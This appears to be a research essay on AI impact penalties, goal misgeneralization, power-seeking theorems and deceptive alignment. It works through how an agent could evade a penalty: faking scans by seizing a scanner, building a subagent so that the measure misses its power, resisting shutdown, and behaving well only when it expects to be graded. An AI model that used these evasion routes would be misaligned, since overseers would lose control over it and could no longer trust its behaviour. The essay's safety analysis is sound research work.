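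More training helped only a little. In the dish maze, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1 percent of the training levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. When they made up a smaller share, 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

The result also depended on how conspicuous the proxy was. The network received the dish maze as a stack of grids of ones and zeros, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. When the researchers reduced the six to one, ordinary training became somewhat robust even with few distinguishing levels. This is a problem for a penalty on attainable utility, because a network can detect a red rug from a single view of the room but has to learn what an action would rule out later.

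### Ignoring the penalty

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about ordinary training can be applied to an impact penalty by treating the penalized reward as the specified reward and the task reward alone as the proxy. A distinguishing level is then one where some policy that is best for the task incurs enough penalty to make it a bad choice overall. This application is an inference, since they do not discuss impact penalties and nobody appears to have run their experiment with one.

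Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best. A policy that ignores the penalty loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the other 99 percent. Its average return is therefore at most 0.01 below the best, so it can count as fully trained.

The loss in a distinguishing level is usually well below 1, so the penalty may have to matter in far more than 1 percent of levels. In the crate example with a penalty weight of 0.67, pushing the crate was worth only 0.116 less than taking the detour. If the crate blocks the way in 1 percent of rooms, a robot that always pushes it loses about 0.001 on average. With a tolerance of 0.02, the robot could keep pushing even if crates blocked its way in 17 percent of rooms.

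Raising the penalty weight λ would make the rare rooms with crates contribute more to the average loss. With crates in 1 percent of rooms, λ would have to exceed about 5.6 before the average loss reached 0.02, but in the gridworlds where reaching the target ends the run, the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. A high λ also widens the range of possible returns, since penalized returns can be negative. If the tolerance is 2 percent of that wider range, the argument for 1 percent of levels holds at any λ.

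The inference depends on several assumptions:

- Returns have been rescaled so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1.
- The state tells the policy which level it is in. In the crate room, the robot can see the crate.
- In the other 99 percent of levels, every policy that is best for the task is also best under the penalized reward. This is only roughly true of AUP, which penalizes ordinary movement slightly, but the example leaves another 0.01 for such small losses.
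- The penalized reward is a fixed function. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues kept raising λ to the end of training, so the theorem would apply only to the final reward.

Above all, the theorem shows what is possible, not how likely it is. A careful policy also passes the 2 percent standard, and the proof doesn't show which of the two a network would learn. The mazes suggest that it could learn the wrong one, since ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of the three when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. But the mazes didn't test a penalty, which might be easier or harder to learn than the location of cheese.

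In SafeLife, the agent was more likely to learn a habit of avoiding green cells than to ignore the penalty completely. Green patterns were often in the way, so the penalty probably mattered in far more than 1 percent of levels, and the networks did become more careful. Few training levels, if any, would have shown the difference between avoiding green cells and minimizing the penalty.

Better optimization doesn't help either when no training level exposes the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is about training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general. In the lemma, two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation and sharply different ones elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favour any of the agents that are optimal in training may then produce one that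 competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. As Hubinger noted, real training methods find some policies more easily than others, but the lemma doesn't show whether they favour general caution over a habit of avoiding green cells.

### Training where the agent does worst

A wrong goal survives ordinary training because a large loss in a rare level hardly affects the average loss. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes a policy's regret on the mix of levels that is worst for that policy. If a mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the worst mix consists of levels with the cheese far from the corner, so the mouse has to train in those.

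Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this prevents goal misgeneralization within the set of levels that training can draw on. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε under any mix of levels, including the mix it encounters in use. The original share of distinguishing levels no longer matters, and designers don't have to know what the proxy is.

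The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell apart two levels that call for different actions, because some regret is then unavoidable. It also weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short of finding the worst levels.

Looking for the levels with the lowest return would not work, because some mazes have walls all round the cheese and every policy scores zero in them. When the researchers tried this, such unsolvable levels filled around 80 percent of the training store for most training mixes, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. Using regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve. With an impact penalty, the equivalent of an unsolvable maze would be a room in which any useful action causes damage.

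In practice, a program called the adversary has to find the high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two existing methods for this. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, so one useful level can produce many. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

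Both methods require the best possible return in a level. The researchers either estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved there or used what they call an oracle, a program written for these mazes that calculates the true maximum.

When 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, every version learned to reach the cheese in the corner maze, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with the oracle avoided misgeneralization in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. When its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

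The results were worse without the oracle. In the maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. High returns rarely occur by chance when there are only three chests, so the agent's best score underestimated the maximum, and the adversary skipped levels that would have helped. Maps of individual agents in the corner maze also showed particular cheese positions that an agent failed to reach.

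If the reward included the penalty, minimax-regret training would concentrate on rooms where ignoring the penalty lowers the return. A robot that always pushes the crate has a regret of 0.116 in a crate room, and none in a room where the best route for the task is still the best once the penalty is counted. The adversary would therefore select crate rooms, even if they were rare at first. If training reduced the worst-case regret to 0.02, the robot could still push the crate in up to 17 percent of attempts, because the guarantee limits lost return rather than damage.

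Estimating regret would be difficult here too. If the robot has always pushed the crate, its best return in that room equals its current return. The estimated regret is therefore zero, and the adversary has no reason to select the room until the robot happens to try the detour.

The method also needs a reliable penalty signal in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable there, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. AUP's penalty can also be wrong there because it depends on learned Q-values. In the earlier crate example, mistaken Q-values made pushing score higher than the detour, so minimax-regret training would assign regret to the detour and train the robot to push.

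Friedl and colleagues prove a comparable result about honesty. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under all conditions matches the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own beliefs. An agent could likewise learn a systematic error in the penalty.

### Goals from earlier training

The theorems assume a single training process with one reward, but developers often train in stages. Brown and Young studied which effects of earlier stages persist. They trained neural-network agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more, though for some agents the two objects were the same. The researchers then ran each of the 108 agents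 100 times in each of 276 new environments and recorded which object it reached first. Each environment had a different pair of objects, and some included a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

Training had not determined how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs that were not used to calculate them. The predictions were correct for about 90 percent of these pairs.

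Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite with the yellow line, so which feature a network learns evidently depends on the details of the set-up. Values learned in the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

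Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version with invented numbers, every feature's value starts at 0, the model learns all features equally fast, and the fixed level is 4.

| Feature or object | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training on a black cross only |
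|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Black cross | 2 | 4 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training has to add only 2 more, which it divides between black and cross. The second stage doesn't change red's value. The agent has learned to reach black crosses, but if it meets a red cross and a black cross together, the model predicts that it will choose the red one about 73 percent of the time.

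The full model lets features differ in how quickly the network learns them and allows training on one feature to affect another. With 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that used only the last stage. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network, and no agent had an impact penalty.

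Their results are still relevant to penalized training, which often happens in stages. For the append-spawn task in SafeLife, Turner and colleagues first trained the AUP agents for 2 million penalized steps on append-still-easy, which has no spawners, and then for 1.9 million on append-spawn. If the agents learned to avoid green cells in the first stage, that habit might have persisted and reduced the pressure to learn anything more general. They might equally have learned general caution first and kept it. The published scores fit either explanation. Gradually raising the penalty weight creates a similar sequence, since the task has most of the influence early and the penalty gains influence later.

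### General caution in language models

The closest evidence on whether caution generalizes comes from language models, though it concerns aversion to risk rather than impact. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models moderately risk-averse about money and other resources. A misaligned AI with this trait might accept a modest, safe payment for cooperating with people instead of attempting a risky rebellion. The trait would have to hold even though the AI's other goals were wrong, as people hope an impact penalty would.

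The researchers defined the intended degree of caution with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40. But it should not be so cautious that it prefers a certain $5 to a 75 percent chance of $600.

They compared two ways of teaching this to four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The baseline methods trained a model on questions from a benchmark, using either worked answers or pairs of better and worse answers. Each question offers a menu of options with exact probabilities. Character training started from a first-person description with statements such as "I am risk-averse". A frozen copy of the model, with this description in its prompt, served as the teacher. The model being trained answered open-ended questions without seeing the description or the benchmark's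 menus, and training moved its word probabilities toward the teacher's.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the benchmark's format. They replaced the numbers with words such as "likely", hid the decision inside a larger task, made the model act through a software tool, or removed the menu and let the model divide a budget freely. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose the intended action in 90 and 95 percent of these cases, while the baselines did so in 46 to 57 percent. The baselines' caution depended on the format, much as the robot's depended on red rugs. When the menu was gone, they often answered in the template from their training and put the whole budget on the gamble.

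On the Gemma models, though, the baselines did at least as well as character training. The Qwen figures also come from the best of twelve descriptions, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. General caution had drawbacks too. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point where the gamble and the safe option are equally good, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

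These experiments show that a network can learn caution that survives a change of format, but that similar scores in the original format don't guarantee it. They did not test this caution in a network that had also learned the wrong task goal. Descriptions of what the model is like worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations, presumably because a language model already knows a lot about how cautious people behave. A gridworld agent lacks that knowledge and has to work out what kind of caution is intended only from the lower scores it receives for some actions.

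## Whose ability to achieve goals the penalty measures

Suppose an agent pursues a learned goal M instead of the specified reward R, but it has also learned general caution, or its designers have built the penalty into its decision rule. It then tries to maximize M minus the penalty. How much this restrains the agent depends on which abilities the penalty measures.

In the gridworld version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty depends on random auxiliary rewards, and R appears only in the task term. Replacing R with M therefore changes the agent's goal but not the penalty for any action. In 2020, Turner proposed a version for very capable agents, in which the penalty measures the agent's ability to pursue R itself. This version closes a loophole in the older penalty, but the argument for the new one assumes that the agent pursues R.

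### Why penalizing power might be enough

If the penalty measures power in general, designers may not need to know M. A robot whose goal is to reach corners and a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels both need a charged battery, and both fail if someone switches them off. A penalty on gaining power should therefore restrain either one.

In the *Reframing Impact* essays, Turner developed this idea into the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that when the best way to pursue an unaligned goal leads to catastrophe, it is usually because power helps achieve that goal. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. The conjecture applies to M as much as to a badly specified R, because the goal's origin doesn't matter. Turner derives it from two claims. People who keep control of the future can still achieve much of what they value, and an agent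 normally has a reason to take that control only if doing so gains it power to pursue its own goal. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. Assuming the conjecture is true, Turner gave an 85 percent probability that a penalty that really measured power would prevent catastrophe.

Turner allowed for exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values hurting people is dangerous even if it has no use for power. An AI could also mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, doubted that such cases were marginal. In one of her examples, an AI earns reward for designing viruses and accidentally lets one escape from the laboratory. The pandemic may kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. A penalty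 on the AI's ability to earn reward would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but not from causing the pandemic.

The conjecture also has to connect the agent's abilities with people's abilities, because the penalty measures only the agent's. Turner gives the example of an intruder who seizes a settlement and hires guards to keep the owner out. The intruder can now farm the land instead of the owner, so a measure of what the intruder can do would show no loss. Limiting the agent's gains is supposed to prevent this, on the assumption that an agent with little power leaves other people about as able to pursue their goals as before.

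### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a state's power as the average attainable utility there over a range of goals. They leave out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result so that it doesn't grow with the length of the future:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V(s) − r(s)]

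Here r(s) is a goal's reward in state s, V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect for that goal starting from s, and the average is over the goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can choose between staying forever and moving permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

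To see why most goals favour staying switched on, suppose an agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three rooms, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Across all the ways to assign any four different rewards to these four outcomes, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters, the agent does best to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of such rearrangements favour power in environments with suitable symmetries, where one set of options includes a copy of another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters in a toy environment. It suggests that, with enough options, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. The paper also extends the results to agents that don't optimize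 perfectly, if changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another.

The theorems do not cover every environment. Suppose four rooms stand in a row, the doors between them open only forward, and entering the last room shuts the agent down. The first room offers the most options, but if rewards are random, it has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so a patient agent usually moves on and gives up options. The original theorems also assume finitely many states and an agent that follows an optimal policy. "Most goals" refers to rearrangements of rewards, which may not resemble the goals that training is likely to produce.

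Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that when the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown. This setup fits the corner-seeking robot, since training left open what it would value in rooms it had never visited.

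The result depends on how Krakovna and Kramar choose the goals and the situation. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they require the learned goal to produce optimal behaviour in the states visited during training but place no other constraint on it. They then construct a new setting in which most of the remaining goals would be better served by avoiding shutdown. Real training also favours some compatible goals over others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the proof replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with one about compatibility with training, and that whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question.

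*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that these theorems assume an agent that maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards. Its analysis suggests that they predict behaviour best when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Turner's 2022 dissertation also reports that the tendency to seek power strengthens as more power comes within reach. A penalty on power may therefore matter most for an agent far more capable than any in the gridworld tests.

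Even where the theorems apply, they supply only part of the argument for the penalty. They give reasons to expect that power would help the agent do better at M. But the penalty can restrain the agent only if the agent also cannot do much better at M without gaining power as the penalty measures it.

### From survival to the agent's own reward

Turner's 2020 revision began with survival as the only auxiliary goal, worth 1 on every step that the agent is running. Resources and resistance to shutdown help an agent survive, so survival seemed a good proxy for power. Writing Q_S for the survival Q-values, the penalty was

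λ · |Q_S(s, a) − Q_S(s, ∅)| / Q_S(s, ∅)

To catch delayed effects, Turner suggested comparing the two courses after a week of waiting.

A clever agent could still defeat this measure. Turner imagined the agent building a machine that watches its behaviour. If the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine cuts the agent's chances of survival back to their original level. The calculation of attainable utility assumes the agent is pursuing survival in this way, so it shows no gain. But the agent is actually pursuing R, so it can become as powerful as it likes.

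Turner's answer was to make R the auxiliary goal. An agent that pursues R wants power in order to get more R, and it can't become better at getting R without raising its attainable utility for R. Turner then changed the formula in three ways:

- The penalty ignores immediate reward. A Q-value includes the reward for the present step, so the agent would have paid for simply doing its job. Turner compared only what it could collect from the next state onward.
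- The divisor is now the value the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. The old divisor grew as the agent became more powerful, which made further gains look smaller. Turner thought that going from 90 to 99 percent of the best possible result probably requires taking power from people, while going from 50 to 90 percent might not.
- Only increases count. A mild plan often gives up some opportunities to earn R, and Turner saw no reason to discourage that.

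With V_R for attainable utility under R, the penalty before weighting became

max(V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

Turner tested the formula in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. The earlier learning agent disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1, and the new version improved on this by doing so only at weights up to 0.125. However, Correction is a weak test because an agent that never does anything gets the best possible score in it.

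There is an obvious objection to using R. The agent maximizes the penalized reward, so perhaps it could become much better at that while its ability to pursue plain R stayed the same. Turner replied that this is impossible beyond a certain point, because the penalty only ever subtracts from R. For every state s,

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

where V_AUP is the most penalized reward the agent can collect. Holding V_R down therefore puts a ceiling on V_AUP. The agent's prospects could still rise toward that ceiling, as Turner acknowledged, but they could not pass it.

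### An agent that pursues M

The inequality holds because the same R appears on both sides. If the agent has learned M, V_M still limits how much penalized M it can collect, but V_R doesn't.

For example, designers train a depot robot to deliver parcels. In training, every parcel that passed the scanner reached a customer, and the robot learned to maximize scans instead of deliveries. It can now take control of the scanner and register parcels that don't exist. The numbers below are invented.

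| Attainable utility | After doing nothing | After taking the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| M, parcels scanned | 2 | 10 |
| R, parcels delivered | 5 | 5 |
| Random goal 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Random goal 2 | 6 | 8 |

The own-reward penalty is zero because control of the scanner doesn't help the robot deliver anything, so raising the penalty weight makes no difference. For the two random goals, the changes add up to 1 + 2 = 3, which is 0.3 after dividing by the total of 10. With another pair of random goals, the penalty might have been zero.

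Even when the penalty registers a change, it may be too small to stop the robot. At λ = 0.67, the random-goal penalty is about 0.2, while the robot can gain up to 8 units of M. Ignoring later penalties, λ would have to exceed about 27 to make the takeover unattractive. A penalty that measures V_M would capture the whole increase from 2 to 10, but the designers would have to know M to write it. If they could read M out of the network, they could also see that it was wrong.

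Counting only increases in attainable utility makes the penalty even less effective against this robot. If it wrecks the delivery vans to get at the scanner, and attainable utility for R falls from 5 to 1, the own-reward penalty is still zero. Turner's reason for ignoring losses relies on the agent wanting R and so avoiding such losses anyway, but this robot wants scans. The original AUP formula also counts losses, so it would at least penalize the robot for wrecking the vans if some of the auxiliary goals required them.

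An own-reward penalty does respond when the robot gains something useful for both goals. Money could pay for more vans as well as more scanners, and a robot that can't be switched off can keep delivering. V_R and V_M then rise together, and the argument for penalizing power has some merit. Even then, Turner's final formula generally limits the penalty for one step to about λ, however much the step raises V_M.

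### Objections that apply even when the agent pursues R

Krakovna objected that the new version could not avoid ordinary side effects even in principle. The vase room supports this objection. At γ = 0.9, the robot's first move along the wall raises V_R to 0.81, compared with 0.729 after a no-op. The difference is 0.081 and the divisor is 0.729 − 0.656 = 0.073, so the penalty is about 1.11λ. Every later move that brings the robot closer to the goal incurs the same penalty, except the last, which ends the run and leaves nothing more to attain.

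After discounting, the direct route is worth 0.729 − 3.01λ and the detour 0.590 − 3.44λ. The direct route is worth more at every penalty weight λ, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase when λ is below about 0.24, and stands still when λ is higher. A penalty based on R can't distinguish the routes by what happens to the vase, because R doesn't depend on the vase.

Krakovna had expected this pattern, in which the agent either optimizes R or does nothing. Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, reached a similar conclusion algebraically. Following the best policy for R incurs the same penalty at each step whether or not that policy gains power. Replacing Turner's divisor with a constant doesn't help much. In a deterministic world where a no-op changes nothing, the penalty then amounts to making states less attractive in proportion to how good they are for R. Shah thought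 this was closer to telling an agent to settle for a good enough result than to measuring its impact.

Turner agreed that own-reward AUP would do badly in SafeLife, but had designed it to stop a superintelligent system from seeking power. Turner argued that such a system might avoid breaking vases because it expected people to punish it, as long as they still had power over it. If designers couldn't stop it from seeking power, they would have no hope of preventing smaller side effects as well. Turner also argued that the conjecture does not concern SafeLife, where no other agent competes for power. Krakovna was unconvinced, since an agent that permanently destroys all green patterns causes a catastrophe for someone who cares only about them.

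Turner and Shah also disagreed about what it means to pursue a goal without becoming better at pursuing it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed there was a natural concept behind the example. He later conceded that critics had good arguments that his preliminary equations fell short, though he remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward for superintelligent systems.

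Leaving immediate reward out of the penalty creates another gap. Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if an agent that maximizes R in the current step is safe. The penalty doesn't discourage an irreversible action that yields a huge reward at once and no later advantage. An agent with a wrong goal could collect M in the same way.

### An agent that builds another agent

Stuart Armstrong found a more general way around penalties on attainable utility. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. There are teleporters in alcoves along the way, and any robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to go anywhere. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting, so its attainable utility rises as the robot moves closer to a teleporter and falls as it moves away. With a heavy enough penalty,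 the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

The robot can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts. While it builds, it stays two moves from a teleporter and incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, it walks into a teleporter and goes to the blue button. The first robot then does nothing forever. Under the stepwise baseline, this incurs no penalty either, because the penalty compares the robot's action with a no-op, and its action is a no-op. Turner wrote in a comment that the main open challenge in impact measurement is that an agent can make the formal measure stop reflecting its actual power.

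Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how the builder can switch on the second robot without a penalty. The builder programs it to wait two turns and then do as it pleases. While it waits, it can't help or hinder the builder, so the builder's attainable utility does not change. Some rollouts fail for a similar reason. If a rollout simulates the builder following a particular policy, the second robot can commit to preserving the builder's abilities whenever the builder follows that policy, and do as it likes otherwise.

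Simulating inaction blocks this last trick, because the builder really is inactive and the second robot can't tell the simulation from reality. The second robot then has to respect some restrictions, but they are weaker than the builder's. It only has to avoid going to the red button, whereas the builder had to avoid becoming *able* to reach it too easily.

The loophole lets an agent that builds a second robot become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. Armstrong therefore thought it undermined AUP, which is meant to limit power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach. The same underlying problem can arise without a second robot. The penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions.

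Turner hoped that using R as the auxiliary goal would remove the incentive. To keep the penalty at zero, the second robot would have to stop the builder from getting better at R, and Turner asked why an agent that wanted R would build such a robot. Armstrong replied with a schedule. If the builder finishes on time, the second robot holds it back for one turn and then maximizes R. If the builder pauses and finishes one turn late, the second robot starts maximizing R at once. The amount of R is the same either way, so continuing to build never looks like a gain over a no-op.

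Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. The no-op was the last arbitrary choice in the formula, and Turner had argued that a randomly selected action would work as well, provided it didn't systematically help the agent. Armstrong's schedule exploits the comparison itself. The schedule still worked after all the earlier revisions, which Turner took as some evidence, though not strong, that this problem was harder than the others.

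An agent that pursues M could build a second robot to pursue M too. If the penalty measures only the agent's ability to earn R, the agent may not need a careful schedule. For example, the depot robot could build a machine that produces false scans, and the own-reward penalty would stay at zero as long as the machine didn't improve the robot's ability to deliver parcels.

### Lowering the weight until the agent is useful

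Designers still have to choose λ, usually by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Reframing Impact* includes a proof that this procedure avoids catastrophe under certain conditions.

Each plan has a utility u between 0 and 1 and an impact I, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest u − λ · I. A plan with more utility and more impact scores higher than a milder one once λ falls below the extra utility divided by the extra impact. As λ falls, catastrophic plans should therefore become attractive late, provided their measured impact is large enough.

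In general, if every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan has at least 0.3 more utility than the worst, the designers have a safety margin of three. Once the agent first chooses a reasonable plan, they can lower λ to a third of its value at that point before the agent could choose a catastrophe. They don't need to list all the plans or know how the agent might overvalue a particular catastrophe, but they must start with λ high enough and lower it in small steps.

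The numbers in this example are invented. The depot robot's penalty measures power well enough to assign taking over the depot ten times as much impact as delivering parcels.

| Plan | Impact | Utility under R | Utility under M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver parcels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Take over the depot | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot pursues R, it starts delivering parcels when λ falls below 0.5. It would take over the depot only if λ fell below 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Designers are therefore safe if they stop lowering λ as soon as they see deliveries.

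If the agent pursues M, it values a delivery at only 0.05, because honest scans are few compared with the number it could fake. It therefore won't prefer delivering to doing nothing until λ falls below 0.05, but it will prefer the takeover to doing nothing once λ falls below 0.1. Designers who keep lowering λ until they see useful work will get the takeover first. The impact measure is as good as before, but the condition that a reasonable plan must be worth a fair amount to the agent no longer holds.

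With an own-reward penalty that assigns the takeover no impact, the robot would choose the takeover no matter how high the penalty's weight was set.

The bound on utility also matters. A critic of the proof worried that a plan with an enormous impact could have an even larger utility, and preferred a hard limit on impact. Turner replied that utility in the proof can't exceed 1. Designers can cap a reward they write, but a goal that emerges from training may be unbounded.

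The procedure can also appear to succeed with a wrong goal. Suppose the designers tune λ in a depot where the robot can't get at the scanner. M and R reward the same work there, and the robot starts delivering parcels at a weight the designers are comfortable with. If they then move it to a depot with an unlocked scanner, that weight does not guarantee that the robot will leave the scanner alone.

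## Agents that behave well because they expect to be scored

The depot robot left the scanner alone until it found one unlocked. Another robot might behave differently in two identical depots because it expects someone to score its work in only one of them. Such a robot's low impact in training is weak evidence that it will have low impact later, because every training run is scored.

### Two reasons to comply

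A reward-seeking agent chooses actions because it expects them to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model, such as a reward model in training, an automatic test in an evaluation or a monitor during use. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

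An agent can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. For example, a robot that walks around vases out of habit can collect the full penalized reward without representing a grader. Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting, so a model might reason about its grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. In the depot, it would leave the scanner alone because taking it would lower today's score. A deceptively aligned agent wants something else and complies to keep that goal. Suppose the robot wants scans and understands that acting on this goal would cause training to change it. The robot delivers parcels until it believes nobody will retrain it, and then takes the scanner.

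*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) sets three conditions for deceptive alignment: the agent's goal extends beyond the next update to its parameters, the agent understands that training selects for some objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end eventually. Some language models now do part of the necessary reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions might affect later training. In the paper's examples, the model appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended, so this is not deceptive alignment.

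Both kinds of agent can earn the same scores in training, even with the penalty included. Once scoring stops, the deceptively aligned robot still has a goal to pursue, but the reward-seeker has no score to aim for, and its training doesn't determine what it will do. It might even behave well, for example by doing what it thinks a good grader would have rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both agents because both act on beliefs about the grader.

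### Why the gridworld agents could show neither

The table-learning agent in the gridworlds looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest estimate of penalized reward. The state includes the positions of the agent and the crate, but not who computes the reward or whether training is continuing, so the agent would take the same action if nobody were scoring it. Its estimates predict scores in a limited sense, but it has no belief about a grader that could be changed without changing the room. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how training selects patterns of reasoning, uses a look-up table as its extreme case of an agent that earns high reward without representing the concept of reward.

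Deceptive alignment would also require a second goal and some knowledge of how training changes the agent, and the table cannot hold either. The planners had a model of the world, but it covered the room and not the training process, and the designers had given them their goal.

A tabular agent could still behave well only when someone is watching. In one gridworld, agents lost 30 points for crossing a certain tile, but only when a supervisor was present. Leike and colleagues' neural networks learned to cross it when the supervisor was away, and a table with separate entries for the two cases could learn the same thing. Such an agent has learned the specified reward correctly, because the reward included no penalty for taking the short cut unsupervised. The fault is in the specification, and the agent needs no belief about being graded to behave this way.

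The networks trained in SafeLife could represent more than a table can, but their only input was the cells of a grid, so they had little from which to learn about scoring. These agents showed no sign of reward-seeking, but that is no reason to expect the same of language models, which learn from a great deal of text about how developers train and test them.

### How a penalty restrains a reward-seeker

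Suppose the depot's grader counts parcels on every run but computes the impact penalty on only some runs. Pushing through a stack of crates saves time and gains the robot 1 point. If the grader computes the penalty, the same act costs 5 points. Let p be the probability that the robot assigns to this. The expected change in its score is

1 − 5p

This is negative only when p is above 1/5, so the robot refrains only while it believes the chance of being scored is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, pushing through has an expected value of −0.5, and at 10 percent, +0.5. Because the robot acts on its belief rather than on the true frequency of checks, it will push through if it puts the chance at 10 percent, even when a grader secretly checks every run. It will also hold back when there are no checks, if it expects them.

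The threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. If the designers make the penalty ten times as heavy, and the robot knows it, the threshold falls to 2 percent. The penalty weight λ therefore affects how a reward-seeker behaves, unless the robot is certain that nobody will compute the penalty. However, no λ could separate general caution from a habit of avoiding red rugs if both led to the same routes in training.

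The robot also pays only for impact that the measure registers. If q is the chance that it registers a particular kind of damage, the expected change is

1 − 5pq

In the earlier calculation, five random auxiliary rewards missed the loss of one state in a hundred about 95 percent of the time. If the robot doesn't know which rewards the designers drew, q is about 0.05. Even if it is certain to be scored, the robot expects to gain 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 from causing the damage. A robot that had learned general caution might still avoid the damage, but a reward-seeker has no reason to.

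Some gaps in the measure are predictable. A reward-seeker that understood why a stepwise comparison misses a vase dropped from a tall building would drop the vase whenever that raised its score, and training would reinforce this. So faults in the penalty formula matter more for a reward-seeker than for an agent with a cruder but sincere aversion to damage.

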